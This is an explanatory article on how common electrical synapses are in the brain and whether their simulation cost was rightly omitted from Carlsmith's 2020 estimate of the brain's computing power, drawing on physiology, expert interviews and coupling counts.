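# How common electrical synapses are in the brain, and how much they add to estimates of its computing power

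## Electrical synapses and the 2020 estimate of the brain's computing power

An electrical synapse carries electric current directly from one nerve cell, or neuron, to another. Most connections in the brain are chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next. Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human brain usually start by multiplying the number of chemical synapses by the rate at which signals arrive at them. Carlsmith (2020) used this method in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and guessed that electrical synapses would add little to the total.

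Whether an estimate built on chemical synapses can leave out electrical ones depends on how many electrical synapses there are and how much work a computer has to do on each one every second. The physics that affects this workload differs a good deal between the two kinds of synapse.

### Neurons, spikes and chemical synapses

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons. A neuron's membrane keeps different concentrations of ions (charged atoms) inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane, typically about −70 millivolts at rest. Input from other neurons pushes this voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and ions rush in, causing a jump in voltage, called a spike or action potential, that lasts about a millisecond.

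The spike runs down the axon, the cell's output fibre, to terminals next to other neurons. There it can trigger the release of a neurotransmitter, which diffuses across a narrow cleft and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. The receptors open ion channels, and the cell's voltage shifts slightly towards or away from its threshold. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that shift in one number, the synaptic weight.

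A typical chemical synapse therefore works in discrete events. It transmits almost nothing between spikes, and even a spike may fail to release any transmitter. Some neurons, including some in early sensory systems, release transmitter continuously in proportion to their voltage, but the estimates discussed here are based on the typical case.

### How a gap junction carries current

At an electrical synapse, the membranes of two cells are only 2 to 3 nanometres apart, and protein channels cross the gap to connect the insides of the cells. Each cell supplies half of every channel, a ring of six proteins called connexins. The main connexin in mammalian neurons is connexin 36. A cluster of these channels is called a gap junction. Connors and Long (2004) write in *Electrical Synapses in the Mammalian Brain* that the first compelling evidence for such synapses came from crayfish and shrimp in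 the late 1950s. Strong evidence from mammals came only in the 1970s, because recording from two neighbouring cells at once is very hard in an intact brain.

The current through the junction follows Ohm's law:

I = g(V1 − V2)

Here V1 and V2 are the membrane voltages of the two cells, g is the conductance of the junction (how easily current passes, the inverse of resistance), and I is the current from cell 1 into cell 2. Current flows from the cell with the higher voltage into the other, lowering the first cell's voltage and raising the second's. So the connection usually works in both directions, whereas a chemical synapse has a sending side and a receiving side. The equation also has no threshold. A 2-millivolt ripple that comes nowhere near causing a spike still changes V1 − V2, so some of it passes to the other cell, and dips in voltage pass as well as rises.

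Electrical synapses also avoid the delay caused by a chemical transmitter. Textbooks tend to put this property first, but it matters less in mammals than one might expect, because the delay at a chemical synapse is only about 150 microseconds at mammalian body temperature, according to Connors and Long.

Some electrical synapses in invertebrates and lower vertebrates conduct better in one direction than in the other, and the conductance of most connexin channels falls when the voltage difference grows large. Connexin 36 behaves almost like an ideal resistor. Curti, Davoine and Dapino (2022), in *Function and Plasticity of Electrical Synapses in the Mammalian Brain*, report that its conductance hardly changes for differences of up to 40 millivolts either way. Beyond that it drops to 30–40% of its maximum, but the drop takes seconds, which is far too slow to affect a single spike. They conclude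 that a plain resistor is an adequate model of the junction in most mammalian circuits.

Physiologists measure the strength of the connection with the coupling coefficient. They inject a steady current into one cell, wait for both voltages to settle, and divide the voltage change in the second cell by the change in the first. For two simple cells the result depends on two resistances, that of the junction (RJ) and that of the second cell's own membrane (R2):

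coupling coefficient = R2 / (R2 + RJ)

If the junction has a resistance of 900 megohms and the second cell's membrane has a resistance of 100 megohms, the coefficient is 100/1,000, or 0.1. Raising the first cell's voltage by 10 millivolts therefore raises the second cell's by 1 millivolt. By the first equation, the current is a conductance of 1/(900 megohms) times the remaining difference of 9 millivolts, or 10 picoamperes, which does produce 1 millivolt across 100 megohms. If the second cell's membrane resistance were 300 megohms, the same junction would give a coefficient of 0.25. The coefficient depends on both the junction and the receiving cell, so it can differ by direction when the two cells are unlike. Bel, Chialva and Rotstein (2026), in *Frequency-dependent coupling in response to oscillatory inputs in minimal networks*, still use this definition and note that transmission is more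 efficient towards the cell whose membrane conducts less.

A value of 0.1 is fairly typical. Curti and colleagues list means of 0.03 to 0.04 for several deeper brain regions and about 0.1 for two classes of interneuron in the neocortex (interneurons act within their local circuit, and those in the cortex usually inhibit their targets). These figures probably understate the coupling at the junction, since most gap junctions are on the dendrites, the cell's input branches, and the signal weakens on its way to the electrode in the cell body.

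Electrical synapses transmit brief signals more weakly than steady ones, because a spike ends before the receiving membrane has had time to charge fully. Between inhibitory interneurons of the neocortex, the coupling coefficient for spikes is about a tenth of the coefficient for steady signals. A 100-millivolt spike therefore produces a bump of around 1 millivolt, called a spikelet, in the receiving neuron, while a sustained change of the same size would produce about 10 millivolts. Slow drifts and rhythms below the spike threshold are also transmitted much better than spikes, so a model that passed signals across gap junctions only when a neuron spiked would omit the signals that gap junctions transmit best.

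### Channels, gap junctions and coupled pairs

A count of "electrical synapses" can mean the number of channels, gap junctions or coupled pairs, and these numbers differ widely. A channel is a single pore. A gap junction is a cluster of channels at one point of contact. A coupled pair is two neurons connected by one or more gap junctions.

Figures from Connors and Long suggest that only about 4–9% of the channels in gap junctions between mature neocortical interneurons are open at any time. Judging by their size, these junctions contain about 150 to 380 channels each. The average measured conductance between two such cells is about 0.2 nanosiemens, and one connexin 36 channel conducts about 14 picosiemens, so roughly 14 open channels would account for all of that conductance.

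The coupled pair is usually the right unit for estimating how much computation a simulation needs. If a model gives each neuron a single voltage, all the junctions between the same two neurons have the same voltage difference, V1 − V2. Their conductances add up to one value of g, so the computer evaluates the equation once for the pair, whether it has one junction or five, with 150 channels per junction or 380. Only a finer model, which divides the dendrites into compartments with separate voltages, would have to treat the junctions individually.

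Neurons can also be coupled indirectly, through other neurons. In the simulated network of *Modelling the Effects of Electrical Coupling between Unmyelinated Axons of Brainstem Neurons*, 30 neurons had 80 to 120 gap junctions among them, or about 5 to 8 per axon. 25% of the possible pairs were directly connected, and most of the rest were linked through one other neuron. Indirect links add nothing to the estimate of computing power, because a model that includes the direct connections already accounts for current flowing through intermediate cells. However, they can make two neurons look directly coupled in a recording when no junction joins them.

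### What Carlsmith set out to estimate

A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP/s means floating point operations per second. Carlsmith writes 1e15 for 1 followed by 15 zeros. For scale, the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to about 1e14 FLOP/s.

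Open Philanthropy wanted the figure to help forecast when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was estimating when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI system, and the computing power needed to train a system depends partly on the power needed to run it. Carlsmith, whose background is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts. He looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software, and he distinguished this from the minimum amount needed. He compared the problem to working out how many bricks it takes to bridge a river by studying one old bridge. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only half as many.

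He considered four methods. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter summary, says that he puts most weight on the first, the mechanistic method, which asks how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The detail he regards as relevant is signalling between cells. Whatever goes on inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals that neuron sends, so a model that gets the signals right may leave out or summarise the rest. The total then has three parts:

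Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling mechanisms

Electrical synapses fall under the last heading, along with signalling by glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), slower chemical messengers and several other processes.

### The arithmetic

Carlsmith's estimate for standard signalling starts with the number of chemical synapses in the brain, which he puts at 1e14 to 1e15. He assumes that each neuron spikes 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, a lower rate than in many earlier estimates, some of which assumed 100. He bases this rate mainly on the brain's energy use. For example, he cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie, which found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Multiplying the number of synapses by the spike rate gives 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses per second. Carlsmith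 calls each arrival a "spike through synapse".

Carlsmith then estimates how many FLOPs each of these events requires. In the simplest case, a spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition and so one FLOP. His upper figure is 100 FLOPs. This covers the 40 FLOPs that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves a margin for complications not yet identified. The resulting estimate for chemical transmission is between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

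A model must also calculate when each neuron fires. This adds a non-negligible amount of computation, even though there are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for every neuron, because Carlsmith assumes that the computer recalculates the state of every neuron at every time step, whether or not anything has happened. A time step is the interval at which a simulation updates its variables. The totals below are for 1e11 neurons.

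| Model of the neuron | FLOPs per step | Time step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from artificial neural networks (ReLU) | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 1e15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 1e17 |
| Deep network fitted to a detailed cortical neuron | about 1e7 | 1 ms | about 1e21 |

Carlsmith's default is the Izhikevich model, a pair of equations that reproduces many known firing patterns with little computation. His upper limit is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the separate ionic currents through the membrane and which he considers more than is needed. The last row comes from a single study, then unpublished, by Beniaguev and colleagues. He thinks it suggests that the complexity of dendrites might require far more computation, but he doesn't consider it strong evidence on its own. The range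 for firing decisions is again 1e13 to 1e17.

Carlsmith makes a similar allowance for learning, meaning the changes in synapses and neurons that come with experience: from under 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike through a synapse. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on its two sides take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update, and the standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, since no one knows how the brain does it. He adds nothing for the other signalling mechanisms, including electrical synapses, because he judges that they would not raise the total meaningfully.

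Three budgets of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s add up to 3e13 to 3e17, but he leaves the range at 1e13 to 1e17 because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to matter much. Based on all four methods, he thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and puts the probability that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

### Charging by the spike and charging by the clock

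The compute estimate for chemical synapses depends heavily on counting their operations only when a spike arrives. If a synapse's weight stays fixed between spikes, a silent synapse contributes zero, and a well-designed program can skip it. Carlsmith cites a 2009 cortex simulator by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues that updates neurons at regular time steps but synapses only when a spike arrives. Updating every synapse at every 1-millisecond step would require 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, which is at or above the top of his range even at one FLOP per update.

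Gap junctions don allow this saving. Current flows through a gap junction whenever the two neurons' voltages differ, and in living neurons they nearly always do. Curti and colleagues identify this continuous communication as what distinguishes electrical synapses from most chemical ones. Even when the voltages match, a program has to compare them to detect it. A simulation with 1-millisecond steps would therefore update each coupled pair 1,000 times a second, but each chemical synapse at most about once. Electrical synapses can therefore be a small minority of the brain's connections and still take up a noticeable share of the computing.

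## What Carlsmith concluded, and the testimony and experiments behind it

Carlsmith guessed that electrical synapses would add little, mainly because he had the sense that experts treat their role in information processing as relatively minor. He did not calculate how much computation they would need, but he noted that gap junction updates would dominate a simulation with 1-millisecond steps unless gap junctions were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses. Later, listing ways his whole estimate might be too low, he named glia and neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust the activity of groups of cells) as the prominent candidates among the other signalling mechanisms. But he added that he felt most uncertain about the arguments on gap junctions and on unusual forms of signalling along axons.

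As a rough guide, Carlsmith expected any of these mechanisms to need little computation if it is slow, if it acts on groups of cells instead of particular ones, if it is uncommon, or if there is little evidence that the brain uses it to perform tasks. He thought neuropeptides would add little, for example, because these signalling molecules diffuse slowly and reach whole populations of neurons. But electrical synapses transmit in a fraction of a millisecond between two specific cells, so the argument that they add little depends on their being rare and playing a minor role.

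His more specific points are possible reasons why neuroscientists pay less attention to electrical synapses than to chemical ones. They may think electrical synapses are rarer, more limited in what they can do, mainly useful for synchronising neurons, and easy to model.

### Rarity

In an endnote, Carlsmith quotes three textbooks on how rare electrical synapses are. Siegelbaum and Koester wrote in 2013 that most synapses in the brain are chemical. Lodish and colleagues, in 2000, called electrical synapses "much rarer", and Purves and colleagues, in 2001, called them "a distinct minority", though one found in all nervous systems. None of the quoted passages gives a count. "Most" would be true whether chemical synapses outnumbered electrical ones by three to one or by a million to one, and the difference matters for an estimate that depends on a factor of about 1,000. The only measurement in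 that endnote, by Wang and colleagues in 2010, covers pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex.

Two of the experts Carlsmith interviewed also pointed to the rarity of gap junctions. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations at the University of Waterloo, thought they would probably add little computation because they are not very common (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019*). Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, said the "bottom line" was that there are comparatively few of them (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*). The published notes contain no figure from either of them.

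Pearlmutter and Eliasmith reasoned the same way about neurons. Pearlmutter expected the computation for firing decisions to be "in the noise" because there are so many fewer neurons than synapses, and Eliasmith thought synaptic input would take three or four orders of magnitude more computation than updating cell voltages. Yet Carlsmith's estimate for firing decisions was as large as his estimate for chemical synapses, because he counted computation for each neuron at every time step. An estimate for gap junctions could be as large if it were made the same way, even if there are few of them.

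Eliasmith leaves gap junctions out of his own models, along with glia and unusual axon signalling. He tests how far simple textbook models can go and adds detail only when it proves necessary. One model, SPAUN, has about 6.5 million simulated neurons and performs perception, pattern recognition and motor control tasks. He would expect his models to do worse if the brain performed these tasks through mechanisms they omit, so he takes their success as evidence that it does not.

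That argument seems fair for the tasks SPAUN performs, but it is weaker for a whole brain, which has some 15,000 times as many neurons. Eliasmith thinks researchers are very far from being able to test what high-level behaviour at that scale requires. Building his models has also given him no direct experience of how much computation it takes to simulate gap junctions.

### Amplification and plasticity

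A small terminal at a chemical synapse can have a large effect on a much bigger cell, because the transmitter opens channels and the receiving cell's own ion gradients then drive the current. Siegelbaum and Koester add that chemical synapses can excite or inhibit, with effects lasting from milliseconds to many minutes, while electrical synapses mainly send rapid, stereotyped signals that raise the voltage. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, said that electrical synapses lack gain, the ability to amplify a signal. He recalled that gain is a key property of transistors.

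The coupling coefficient supports his claim. It is below 1 for any junction with some resistance, so a steady voltage change in one cell always produces a smaller one in the next.

The neurons on either side do amplify signals, however. In the mesencephalic trigeminal nucleus, a group of sensory neurons in the brainstem, strong electrical synapses can make a quiet neuron spike within 2 milliseconds of its neighbour, according to the review *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* (2022). Curti and colleagues stress that ion channels in the rest of the membrane help determine how well signals cross the junction. Most coupled neurons pass slow signals best, but in this nucleus, channels active near the resting voltage favour a middle band of frequencies. The Canadian Association for Neuroscience's *Multiplexing through dendritic gap junctions* describes how Gautam Awatramani's team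 at the University of Victoria found amplification in the retina too. Nearly simultaneous spikes in coupled cells there depend on gap junctions, chemical synapses and active channels in the dendrites acting together.

A model that already calculates when each neuron fires will include some of this amplification without extra arithmetic at the junction. Amplification in the dendrites is harder to account for, because a model with one voltage per neuron would miss it, and a model with many dendritic compartments would need more computation for chemical inputs as well as electrical ones.

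Electrical synapses can inhibit as well as excite, so the textbook contrast between the two effects also needs qualifying. After a spike, a neuron's voltage often dips below its resting level. The dip can last much longer than the spike, so less of it is lost on the way through the junction, and the neighbouring cell may receive more inhibition than excitation. A junction can also weaken an excitatory input by letting some of its current drain into the neighbour.

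The strength of an electrical synapse can also change. Carlsmith quotes a 2005 article by Bullock and colleagues, who noted that neuroscientists at first considered electrical transmission primitive. They added that the channels in a gap junction are not necessarily open, and that a whole junction may carry no current until chemical transmission from the same neuron modifies it. Curti and colleagues later reported that calcium/calmodulin-dependent kinase II, an enzyme well known from research on learning, takes part in the plasticity of connexin 36 synapses, though its exact target there is unknown. In the retina, light levels adjust the strength of coupling through dopamine, nitric oxide and adenosine. In the suprachiasmatic nucleus, which regulates the body's daily rhythms, there is evidence that coupling changes over 24 hours.

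These changes make electrical synapses more versatile than the textbooks Carlsmith quotes suggest, but probably add little to the computation needed to simulate them. A program could occasionally adjust the conductance g to follow the light level or the time of day, and use the same equation in between. The computation would increase noticeably only if g had to be recalculated every few milliseconds.

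### Synchrony and other functions

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave two reasons why gap junctions might need little computation. Sometimes the coupling is so fast that modellers treat the connected cells as a single neuron, which would reduce the computation the model needs. Many researchers also think gap junctions support oscillations or other coherent activity across a network, which might not take much computation. He left open whether they could create non-linear interactions that need more.

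Merging the cells could work only where coupling is very strong, because two cells with the typical coupling coefficient of 0.1 can behave quite differently. There is much better evidence that gap junctions synchronise neurons. Researchers have recorded correlated activity in coupled cells in the cortex, thalamus, cerebellum and several other regions.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from mice that lack the gene for connexin 36. *On the Diverse Functions of Electrical Synapses* summarises work by Long and colleagues from 2002 on the inferior olive, a brainstem structure that sends error signals to the cerebellum. The voltage of neurons there oscillates at 1 to 10 hertz, and in normal mice coupled cells oscillate in sync. Without connexin 36, individual cells still oscillate, but out of sync, and more of their spikes are uncorrelated. Long and colleagues suggested that current draining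 through the junctions helps coupled cells fire reliably at the peak of the oscillation by stopping them from firing in the trough.

The Purkinje cells in the cerebellum that receive these signals also become less synchronised. Van Der Giessen and colleagues found in 2008 that the knockout interferes with motor learning, so even "mere" synchrony can affect what an animal can do.

Results from the cortex are less consistent. In some experiments, knocking out connexin 36 or blocking gap junctions disrupted correlated spiking in inhibitory interneurons. But Salkoff and colleagues (2015) and Neske and Connors (2016) found that synchrony in the fast gamma rhythm did not depend on connexin 36 or on the strength of electrical coupling.

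Knockouts are hard to interpret because they can understate or overstate a gene's normal role. Stephen Larson, who co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate the nematode worm *C. elegans*, said in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Stephen Larson, 2019-2020* that when biologists remove a gene, other genes may compensate, which can hide what the removed gene normally does. A deficit in an adult knockout could also partly reflect abnormal development, because gap junctions are most common in many brain areas during the first two weeks after birth and may help chemical circuits mature.

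The experiment Carlsmith himself cites, by Trenholm and colleagues in 2013, concerns a delay in vision rather than synchrony. The retina takes time to process an image, so by the time its output neurons respond to a moving object, the object has moved on. Trenholm and colleagues recorded from mouse retinal ganglion cells that respond most strongly to edges moving in one direction. Of the four types of these cells, the type that prefers upward movement has cells that are electrically coupled to each other, so the researchers could compare them with uncoupled cells that do much the same job.

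They moved bars of light across the retina at 150 to 1,800 micrometres per second. Uncoupled cells began firing after an apparent delay of about 99 milliseconds, so faster bars had travelled further by the first spike. At the top speed, the bar's leading edge was 81 micrometres past the cell body by then. Coupled cells began firing when the edge was about 114 micrometres short of the cell body, whatever the speed, and their apparent delay was only 18 milliseconds. The correction applied only to the first spikes, and peak firing still lagged behind the bar in both groups.

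The correction happens because each cell primes the next one along the bar's path. A faster bar makes the cells fire faster, which strengthens the priming and offsets the greater distance the bar covers during the delay. A drug that blocks gap junctions impaired the correction, as did showing the bar through a 150-micrometre opening, which kept it from stimulating cells earlier in its path. The correction returned to normal when the bar approached from more than 300 micrometres away, a distance of three or four cells.

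This computation is useful and does more than keep cells in step, but modeling it takes little computing power. Trenholm and colleagues reproduced the effect with a chain of model cells, each adding its ordinary input to a scaled signal from the cell before it. They had to tune only the strength of the coupling, although the model also included a known mechanism for adjusting each cell's sensitivity. The correction reached its full size by the sixth cell. The coupling takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per cell at each step, so although the result is good evidence that electrical synapses help the retina do its work, it gives no evidence that modeling them requires much computation.

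There is less evidence for other proposed functions. Models often predict that electrical synapses can make neurons fire alternately instead of together. In slices of cerebellum, sparse input briefly switched coupled Golgi cells, a type of inhibitory interneuron, from synchronous to asynchronous firing. Recordings from living animals have not shown these cells firing alternately.

In *Long-term editing of brain circuits using an engineered electrical synapse* (2026), Ransey, Thomas and colleagues added electrical synapses instead of removing them. They altered two connexin proteins from the white perch, a fish, so that the two dock with each other but not with the major connexins in the mammalian nervous system. If one type of neuron makes the first protein and another type makes the second, junctions should form only between those two types. In worms and mice, the method strengthened communication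 between the chosen cells and changed behaviour. The research group's university presented the work as a step towards treatments that bypass broken brain connections (Duke University School of Medicine, *Study unveils precise way to rewire brain circuits to boost resilience*, 2026).

Adding a connection avoids some of the ambiguity of a knockout, because the change in behaviour follows from new coupling between known cells. But the method can join different types of neuron, whereas most natural coupling in mammals is between neurons of the same type, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the brain's own electrical synapses contribute. It also doesn't directly affect the computing estimate, because a connection that alters an animal's behaviour may still take only a few operations to simulate.

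### Simple junctions in complicated networks

Pearlmutter also argued that gap junctions would be easy to model, because they are roughly linear and involve no time delays. Connexin 36 behaves like a resistor, which supports his point about linearity. Without a delay, a program can use the two cells' present voltages and doesn't have to store earlier ones.

Larson was more worried about the effect of gap junctions on the network as a whole. According to Open Philanthropy's record of his view, they can contribute to non-linear and even near-chaotic dynamics, and as a rule of thumb, a more non-linear system takes more computation to simulate.

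These positions are compatible. Neurons are strongly non-linear, because a small change in voltage can decide whether a spike occurs, so linear connections between them can still produce complicated behaviour. That doesn't increase the number of operations needed to evaluate a junction once, but it could increase the total if the simulation needed shorter time steps to stay accurate. Near-chaotic dynamics would also make it hard to reproduce the exact sequence of spikes in a particular brain, since small errors grow. But Carlsmith was asking what it takes to perform the brain's tasks, and a model might do that without matching every spike. Larson's point is a reason to be careful about the time step, but it doesn't include an estimate of how much gap junctions would add.

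### How much weight the testimony can bear

Carlsmith warned that he had not rigorously tried to interview a representative sample of the field, and that the way he found his experts plausibly favoured people sympathetic to lower estimates. On gap junctions he cites only five interviewees. One is a physicist who talked with him mainly about how much energy computation uses, and the notes describe none of the five as a specialist in electrical synapses. Each set of notes contains only two or three sentences on the subject. These read like reasonable first reactions from knowledgeable people, and it would be unfair to treat them as considered estimates.

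The field's lack of attention to gap junctions is also ambiguous. Neuroscientists may leave them out because they do little, or because a simpler model is easier to understand and fit to data. Carlsmith drew this distinction for models of single neurons, noting that the model that best suits a researcher's current purpose may differ from one that would be sufficient to reproduce what the brain does. Erik De Schutter, another of his interviewees, thought many common simplifications lack solid scientific foundations and are closer to "the way we do things".

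Measurement may also play a part. Larson suspected a streetlight effect, in which scientists give too much theoretical importance to the processes they can measure most easily. Marblestone thought that the available tools severely limit neuroscience. This problem plausibly affects electrical synapses, because the standard test for them requires recording from two neighbouring neurons at once. Curti and colleagues write that researchers have only recently recognised the functional impact of electrical synapses and how their strength can change.

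The experts may still be right. Carlsmith knew that their consensus might rest more on old assumptions and experimental limits than on good evidence, and he deferred to it anyway, which was defensible for one item in a long list. But the argument depends most on electrical synapses being rare, and experts have badly misjudged abundance before. Carlsmith himself gives the example of the widely accepted claim that the brain has ten glial cells for every neuron, which better counts revised to roughly one to one.

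## How many electrical synapses anatomy and recordings find

The experts Carlsmith consulted called electrical synapses rare without giving a number, and no one has counted them across a whole human brain. Researchers have counted them in samples of particular cell types, mostly from rodents. Scaled up, those samples suggest that a human brain has roughly 10 billion to 100 billion pairs of electrically coupled neurons. It has 1e14 to 1e15 chemical synapses, so coupled pairs would be 1,000 to 100,000 times rarer. Carlsmith thought gap junctions would start to dominate a simulation if they were about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses, so the accuracy of the counts matters.

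### What each method can detect

The most direct test is a paired recording, the two-electrode method that gives the coupling coefficient. The work is slow, and researchers nearly always do it in brain slices, where cutting removes some cells and severs the branches of others. They also tend to pick cells close together, often from young animals. In the thalamic reticular nucleus, a sheet of inhibitory neurons around the thalamus, insulation on nearby fibres hides the cells once a rodent's eyes have opened. Every paired recording of electrical synapses there has therefore come from juveniles, according to Vaughn, Uygun and colleagues (2026), in *Photomapping electrically coupled networks of the mature thalamus and cortex*.

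Recordings from brain slices can miss many connections. In *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex*, Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues (2021) recorded from up to eight neurons at once and modelled what they had missed. Their estimates of peak connection probability rose two- to threefold when they corrected for severed axons, the depth of the cells and electrical noise, and noise had a larger effect than severed axons. This correction applies to chemical synapses and doesn't carry over directly to gap junctions, but it gives an idea of how much slice recordings can undercount connections.

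Paired recordings can also overcount electrical synapses when two cells are coupled only indirectly. In *Feed-forward recruitment of electrical synapses enhances synchronous spiking*, Hoehne, McFadden and DiGregorio (2020) suspected indirect coupling in some pairs with coupling coefficients between 0.02 and 0.05, where a spike in one cell didn't always produce a detectable spikelet in the other.

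Vaughn and colleagues found a way to test mature tissue with one electrode. They made neurons sensitive to light, recorded from a single hub cell and gave it just enough current to fire. Then they shone light on its neighbours one at a time. A coupled neighbour sends current through the junction when it spikes, so the hub fires earlier. Stray light can have the same effect, so they corrected for it by lighting an empty spot at the same distance. They detected coupling in 12 of 34 tested connections in control animals, but in only 1 of 36 when they suppressed connexin 36, which is good evidence that the method detects gap junctions.

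Older studies often injected a dye and counted the cells it reached. Dye can pass through several junctions in a row, so these counts can include indirect partners as well as direct ones. In the juvenile reticular nucleus, dye stained an average of 7 neurons, and sometimes 10 to 20. In adults, by contrast, Vaughn and colleagues found one to four direct partners per coupled hub neuron.

Anatomists can label connexin 36 with antibodies and count the spots along a dendrite. This works in adult tissue and can find junctions far from the cell body, but it misses junctions made of other proteins and doesn't show whether the channels are open. Several junctions can also connect the same two cells, so finding the number of partners requires tracing the cells on the other side. Electron microscopy can show the junction itself if the tissue is well prepared and the resolution is high enough.

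### From coupling probability to partners

A coupling probability is the share of tested pairs that are coupled, not the share of a neuron's synapses that are electrical. If 0.5% of pairs are coupled and a neuron has 1,000 neighbours within reach, it has five electrical partners. A coupling probability of 50% among ten suitable neighbours also gives five partners. If the neuron receives 5,000 chemical synapses, those five partners make up about 0.1% of its connections.

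Probability falls with distance, so the number of partners is a sum:

partners = sum over distances of (suitable neurons at that distance × coupling probability at that distance)

In the reticular nucleus, Vaughn and colleagues found coupling in 42.5% of tested pairs within 50 micrometres and 11.3% of pairs 50 to 100 micrometres apart. If a neuron has ten suitable neighbours within 50 micrometres, it would be coupled to an average of 4.3 of them. In a flat sheet of evenly spaced cells, another 30 cells would lie 50 to 100 micrometres away, adding 3.4 partners. In a solid block of tissue, 70 cells would lie at that distance, adding 7.9 partners. A physiologist who tested only cells within 50 micrometres would therefore report a high coupling probability but miss about half the partners.

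*Structured Connectivity in Cerebellar Inhibitory Networks* describes electrical connections in the outer layer of the cerebellum that are confined to one plane, so multiplying by the number of neighbours in a sphere would overestimate the number of partners there.

### Pyramidal cells

Pyramidal cells make up most of the neurons in the cortex, so even an average of less than one electrically coupled partner per cell affects the total number of electrical synapses. Carlsmith's endnote on rarity gives two probabilities that a pair of pyramidal cells is coupled, 0.5% and 1.4%. *Electrotonic Coupling between Pyramidal Neurons in the Neocortex* (Wang, Barakat and Zhou, 2010) is the source of the 0.5%. It reports 10 coupled pairs among about 2,000 tested in layer 5 of the cortex, in rats 14 to 43 days old and ferrets 6 to 9 weeks old. Wang and colleagues quote the 1.4% from earlier work on CA1,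 a part of the hippocampus. By comparison, Campagnola and colleagues put the peak probability of a chemical connection between excitatory cells in mouse visual cortex at about 5% before corrections.

All ten coupled pairs had cell bodies that touched, overlapped or lay within a few micrometres of each other. Only 201 of the tested pairs were that close, so 5% of those were coupled. This makes it doubtful that the 0.5% probability applies to all 1,000 neighbours a pyramidal cell might have within reach. If we assume a cell touches about five others, a 5% chance of coupling with each gives an average of 0.25 coupled partners.

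Evidence from gene activity also suggests a low number. In adult rat somatosensory cortex, *Expression of gap junction protein connexin36 in multiple subtypes of GABAergic neurons* reports that three non-overlapping groups of inhibitory interneurons made up 64%, 25% and 9% of the cells expressing connexin 36. All other cells, including pyramidal cells, made up the remaining 2% or so. But a different protein may couple pyramidal cells. Wang and colleagues noted that no one had clearly identified the channels involved.

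The coupling Wang and colleagues recorded was also surprisingly strong. The average coefficient was 0.54, compared with 0.11 in three pairs of interneurons, and in eight of the ten coupled pairs a train of spikes in one cell made the other fire from rest. Cutting the slice or attaching the electrodes might have fused the two membranes. To avoid damage, they chose cells 20 to 60 micrometres below the cut surface. They also showed that the spikes in the two cells had different shapes, which rules out two electrodes in the same cell but doesn't entirely rule out partial fusion. If some of the ten pairs were artefacts, the true rate of coupling is even lower.

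Testing neighbouring cells could also undercount junctions, because those far out on the axons of widely separated cells would be hard to find this way. Three of the four pairs with both axon trunks stained had possible contacts between axons, 16 to 150 micrometres from the cell bodies. The recordings therefore can't exclude five partners per pyramidal cell, though that seems a generous upper value.

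### Interneurons of the cortex

Inhibitory interneurons have many more electrical partners. Wang and colleagues cite coupling probabilities above 50% for nearby pairs. In mature mouse cortex, Vaughn and colleagues found coupling in 6 of 15 tests between interneurons containing the protein somatostatin, but in only 3 of 32 between those containing parvalbumin. These samples are small, and many of the tested cells were farther apart than in a typical paired recording.

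The best-known estimate of network size comes from Amitai, Gibson and colleagues (2002), in *The Spatial Dimensions of Electrically Coupled Networks of Interneurons in the Neocortex*. They recorded from pairs of interneurons in layer 4 of rat somatosensory cortex and found that coupling disappeared beyond 200 micrometres. They used these recordings, along with the density of each cell type and the reach of its dendrites, to estimate that each interneuron is measurably coupled to 20 to 50 others. That figure includes indirect coupling, so each interneuron must have fewer direct partners.

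Anatomical counts differ by a factor of about ten. *From Neuron Biophysics to Orientation Selectivity in Electrically Coupled Networks* (Amsalem, Van Geit and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2006 count by Fukuda and colleagues in cats. Each large basket cell containing parvalbumin had about 60 gap junctions on its dendrites. At about two junctions per connection, each cell would be connected to about 30 others.

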